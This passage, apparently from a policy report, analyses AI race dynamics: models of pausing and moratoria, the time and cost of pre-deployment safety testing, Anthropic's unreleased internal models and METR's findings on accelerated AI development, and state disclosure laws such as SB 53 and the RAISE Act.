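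In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a longer lead can make a state more willing to pause. Suppose the 0.15 points of capability that a state gains by racing amount to a three-month lead. Their formulas then imply that, if its rival raced, a leader two months ahead would pause only if a catastrophe were more than 4.3 times as bad as winning is good. A leader ten months ahead would always pause.

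### The price of safety

Knowing what share of its compute, staff or money a company devotes to safety would not be enough to work out the cost of safety. A 5% share could remove most of the danger or hardly any, depending on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured. Anthropic's plan to move more staff to safety work therefore shows a change in priorities, but not the cost of safety.

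More is known about how long testing takes. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most serious risks, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, gives the same minimum for substantially new systems. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before the model's release in August 2025 and worked actively for three of them. Measuring a single model's time horizon usually takes METR at least one to two weeks.

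Four weeks is about a third of a three-month lead, and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes would use up most or all of it. The effect on the race also depends on decisiveness. With Gan's fitted value and three evenly matched companies, a four-week delay would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 32%, and a 90-day delay would lower it to 29%.

These calculations assume that testing delays development, but it may delay only the release. A company can train its next model while evaluators test the last one, so it may lose some revenue but little capability. But testing only finds problems, and fixing them could take much longer. There is no reliable figure for full precautions, because nobody yet knows what it would take to make AI safe once it surpasses top human experts.

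In the 2013 model with public capabilities, how careful the leader can be depends on how long full precautions would delay it, and that figure is not known. At maximum enmity, a leader three months ahead can take full precautions if they delay it by three months or less. If they would delay it by a year, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%.

### What rivals can see

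The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November. The oldest, Model 2, had therefore been finished for at least three months.

A secret lead can be small even when the delay is long. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that Model 2 was only 1.5 index points ahead, or about a month of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that this estimate is too low because the company may not have given the model many general skills. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

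Hidden models also make it harder to tell how fast a company is moving. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain its progress as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but that this explanation does not fit once the internal models are included. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

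Rivals learned from the METR investigation roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how to copy it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. Disclosing speed without methods is close to the kind of transparency that helps in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. But the disclosure came late, since METR published its estimate 13 months after the speed-up began around October 2025.

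METR's exercise with four companies in early 2026 was voluntary. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without the public finding out. A rival therefore could not have treated a company's absence from the report as evidence that the company had something to hide.

State laws require AI developers to disclose some safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A draft federal bill would combine similar rules with regular outside audits but block state laws on AI development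 for three years, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Published frameworks and incident reports can show how a company says it manages risk and what has gone wrong, but they are unlikely to show rivals how capable the company's unreleased models are, how much compute it puts into research or whether it has secretly sped up. A race model in which developers see each other's progress immediately therefore assumes more visibility than these laws provide.

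The length of the delay before release could determine whether pacing works. If a unit of time in Fudenberg and Koh's example with hidden models is a year, then at a hazard of 0.6 pacing can be sustained with a one-month delay but not a three-month one. Longer safety testing before release could make an agreement harder to sustain, unless evaluators told rivals about the model during testing.
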